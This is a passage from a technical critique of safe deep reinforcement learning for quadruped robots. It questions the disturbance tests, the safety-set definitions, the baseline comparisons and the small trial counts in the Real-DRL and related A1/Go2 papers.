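
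As on the cart-pole, the benefit could come from the teacher's recorded actions or just from the extra practice that takeovers allowed. Cao and colleagues also plot higher and steadier rewards with the teacher, but either explanation could produce those curves.

The number of test walks is a bigger problem, since each paper includes one video of this test and no count of trials. A student that fails one walk in five would still pass a single test 80% of the time.

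### Kicks, dropped loads and a communication fault

Mao and colleagues then exposed the full system to five disturbances that had not occurred in the student's training:

- random noise in the student's actions, as on the cart-pole
- a load of about 4 lb (1.8 kg) that drops suddenly onto the robot's back
- a kick from a person
- a sudden push from the side
- a denial-of-service fault, in which late or blocked computation or communication disrupts control

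The paper describes the fault as a real one in the platform, with an unknown cause. The researchers tested three combinations: noise with the dropped load, noise with the fault and a kick, and noise with the side push. The paper reports that the robot stayed safe in all three, again based on a video.

The noise stops mattering after a takeover, but the load, the kick and the push act on the robot's body whichever controller is active.

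A kick can easily exceed what the safety proof allows. The A1's settings permit an unmodelled forward acceleration of at most about 0.54 m/s². If a kick changes the robot's speed by 0.1 m/s within one control step, the acceleration is 3 m/s², more than five times the limit. The published settings also fail the theorem's conditions, so surviving a kick is evidence that the controller is robust in practice, but it doesn't confirm the proof.

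If the denial-of-service fault blocks the link between the computer and the robot, it stops the teacher's commands as well as the student's, and a takeover has no effect until the link recovers. How serious this is depends on how long the fault lasts, which Mao and colleagues don't report. One missed command leaves a 33-millisecond gap, which may barely affect the robot, but half a second without commands could be enough to make it fall.

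It is also hard to tell how much of the robot's resistance to kicks comes from the architecture. For basic motion control, the A1's software includes a model predictive controller, a standard method that plans a short way ahead, and this may absorb much of a kick by itself. The paper doesn't describe kicking the robot equally hard while it walked with the pre-trained policy alone, which would have shown what the teacher added. If each combination ran once, three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

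### Rough ground and ice in simulation

The Go2 test is longer and has more comparisons. It takes place in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator from NVIDIA. The robot starts on flat ground and continues over uneven terrain with loose stones, trees, large rocks and unexpected patches of ice. It has to reach four waypoints by coming within 0.3 m of each.

A navigation module turns depth-camera images into a map, finds an efficient path through it and sends the planned motion to the walking controller. All the methods compared have this module. Unlike on the A1, Real-DRL's student learns from scratch in this experiment.

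Mao and colleagues compare Real-DRL with its teacher controlling the robot alone and with four other methods. CLF-DRL (Westenbroek and colleagues, 2022) trains a network with a reward for moving closer to the target state. Phy-DRL, the basis of the student in the SeC-Learning Machine, adds a fixed linear controller to the network. Neither method has a backup. Neural Simplex and runtime assurance (a family of similar designs from aviation and driving) have one, but Mao and colleagues describe its model as fixed.

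The results after 4,500 training episodes were:

| Method | Waypoints reached | Outcome | Time | Average power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | 0 | Fell | – | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | 1 | Hit an obstacle | – | 508 W | – |
| Runtime assurance | 2 | Fell | – | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | Hit an obstacle | – | 488 W | – |
| Teacher alone | 4 | Finished | 55.5 s | 483 W | 26,818 J |
| Real-DRL | 4 | Finished | 45.3 s | 479 W | 21,742 J |

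Real-DRL took about 18% less time and used 19% less energy than its teacher. Their average power differed by less than 1%, so the robot used less energy mainly because it arrived sooner.

The teacher finished the course without any learning, so a safe way to cross this terrain was available from the start. Training for 4,500 episodes cut the crossing time by ten seconds.

### What counts as safe on this course

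Two of the four failures were collisions, which the coordinator doesn't monitor. The printed safety set for the Go2 limits forward speed, height and two angles, but not the distance to obstacles, so a robot can walk into a tree at the correct speed and height without triggering a takeover. The theorem therefore could not have guaranteed that Real-DRL would avoid collisions. Obstacle avoidance is handled by the navigation module, helped by a penalty in the student's reward. The collisions of Phy-DRL and Neural Simplex may reflect poor tracking of the planned path, but they are weak evidence about whether a backup with a fixed model can keep a robot upright.

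The limits do not clearly rule out falls either. The height may differ from its command by up to 0.6 m. If the commanded height is about 0.3 m, as in the group's other Go2 paper, a robot lying on its belly is still within the limit. One of the two angles is pitch, and the paper calls the other "raw", which could be a misprint for roll or yaw. If it means yaw, a robot lying on its side could satisfy every limit.

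Staying in the safety set is a different result from not falling. The proof concerns the safety set, but the comparison reports falls and collisions, which are more useful to someone who owns a robot.

### Where the extra speed comes from

*Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, the group's other Go2 paper, gives details that suggest why the full system is faster than its teacher. The commanded speed is 0.4 m/s. The student keeps control while its speed is within 0.28 m/s of the command, so it can walk at up to 0.68 m/s before the teacher takes over. The student's reward also favours reaching waypoints quickly, whereas the teacher only brings the robot back towards the command.

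In that experiment, the teacher alone took 59.3 seconds and the full system took 45.4. If the teacher averaged 0.4 m/s and both followed the same path, the full system averaged about 0.52 m/s, well inside the range where the student is free to act. Much of the gain could therefore come from walking faster than the commanded speed.

That is still useful to learn, especially if the student slows down where the ground is difficult. But a teacher with a commanded speed of 0.52 m/s might do as well without any training, and neither paper reports trying this. It is also unclear how much of the course the student walked, because Mao and colleagues plot the teacher's activation ratio for the cart-pole but not for the Go2.

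### The same baseline, with a different result

The wild-environments paper tests each learning method at three stages of training, while Real-DRL tests at only one. The wild-environments course has uneven ground, movable stones and obstacles, but its description doesn't mention the patches of ice.

| Method | After 1,500 episodes | After 3,000 | After 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | Fell and hit an obstacle, 0 waypoints | Fell, 0 waypoints | Fell, 1 waypoint |
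| Phy-DRL | Fell, 0 waypoints | Hit an obstacle, 2 waypoints | 4 waypoints in 56.6 s |
| Full system | Hit an obstacle, 2 waypoints | Finished in 48.6 s | Finished in 45.4 s |

The full system had a collision when tested after 1,500 episodes, which casts some doubt on the claim of lifetime safety. The paper doesn't specify whether the teacher was active during that test. If it was, its protection doesn't extend to collisions. If it was off, the table describes the student alone, not the full system. After 3,000 episodes the system was already faster than its teacher, and another 1,500 episodes made it only three seconds faster.

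Even more surprisingly, Phy-DRL reached all four waypoints after 4,500 training episodes without a fall or a collision, and was slightly faster than the teacher. The table nevertheless marks the run as unsuccessful, perhaps by mistake. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, Phy-DRL trained for the same number of episodes hit an obstacle after one waypoint.

The ice or other differences between the two set-ups could explain the change. But the full system's time was almost identical in the two papers (45.4 and 45.3 seconds), and the teacher was faster in the one with ice, so the second course was probably not much harder. It seems at least as likely that Phy-DRL's result varies a lot from one training run to the next. In that case, one run per method isn't enough to rank the methods, or even to show that Phy-DRL needs a teacher to finish the course.

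The wild-environments paper plots the cumulative number of falls during training for each method. This measure covers more than one run, and it addresses whether learning is safe much more directly than a single walk at the end does. The text doesn't state any totals, though totals from several training runs would be among the most useful numbers in this line of work.

### Baselines, authors and the cost of repeating the tests

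On their project page, Mao and colleagues present the Go2 experiment as a comparison with state-of-the-art safe methods. Except for Phy-DRL, which is the group's own, each method's result depends on how well they adapted it. The original Neural Simplex work has no backup for a legged robot, so somebody had to design one for the Go2, and the quality of that backup matters as much as the architecture. The paper doesn't describe the backup beyond calling its model static.

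Neither Go2 comparison includes the most obvious competitor, a policy that trains in simulation on very varied terrain and then runs unchanged on the robot. The wild-environments paper discusses such policies, along with work by Laura Smith and colleagues in 2022 on fine-tuning legged robots in the real world. It argues that these methods don't let a robot keep learning safely after deployment. That may be right, but a policy that could already cross the ice would not need to keep learning to do so.

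All the quadruped results in this section come from five researchers. Cao, Mao, Cai, Sha and Caccamo wrote the SeC-Learning and wild-environments papers, and Mao, Cai and Sha wrote Real-DRL with Cao's help on the A1. This is normal for a young method, but a mistake in shared code or a shared habit in tuning the baselines could affect every result. Agreement between these papers therefore adds less confidence than agreement between separate laboratories would.

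The experiments also don't show a student learning from scratch on hardware. The A1's student had already learned to walk and needed five minutes of adjustment on the real robot. The Go2's student started untrained, but in simulation, and it trained for 4,500 episodes, or about 57 hours of walking if each episode lasted about as long as a successful crossing. An untrained student on a real robot would need far more takeovers than the A1's student did, and the teacher would have to succeed in nearly all of them. The wild-environments paper proposes a test on a real Go2 as the next step, but the Go2 in Real-DRL is still simulated.

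Repeating the tests on a larger scale should not be very difficult. The group has released code for both Go2 experiments, so another laboratory could train each method twenty times without owning a robot. The A1 test needs hardware but little time. Training twenty students for five minutes each would take 100 minutes of walking, and testing each student on ten walks with the teacher off would add 50 minutes.
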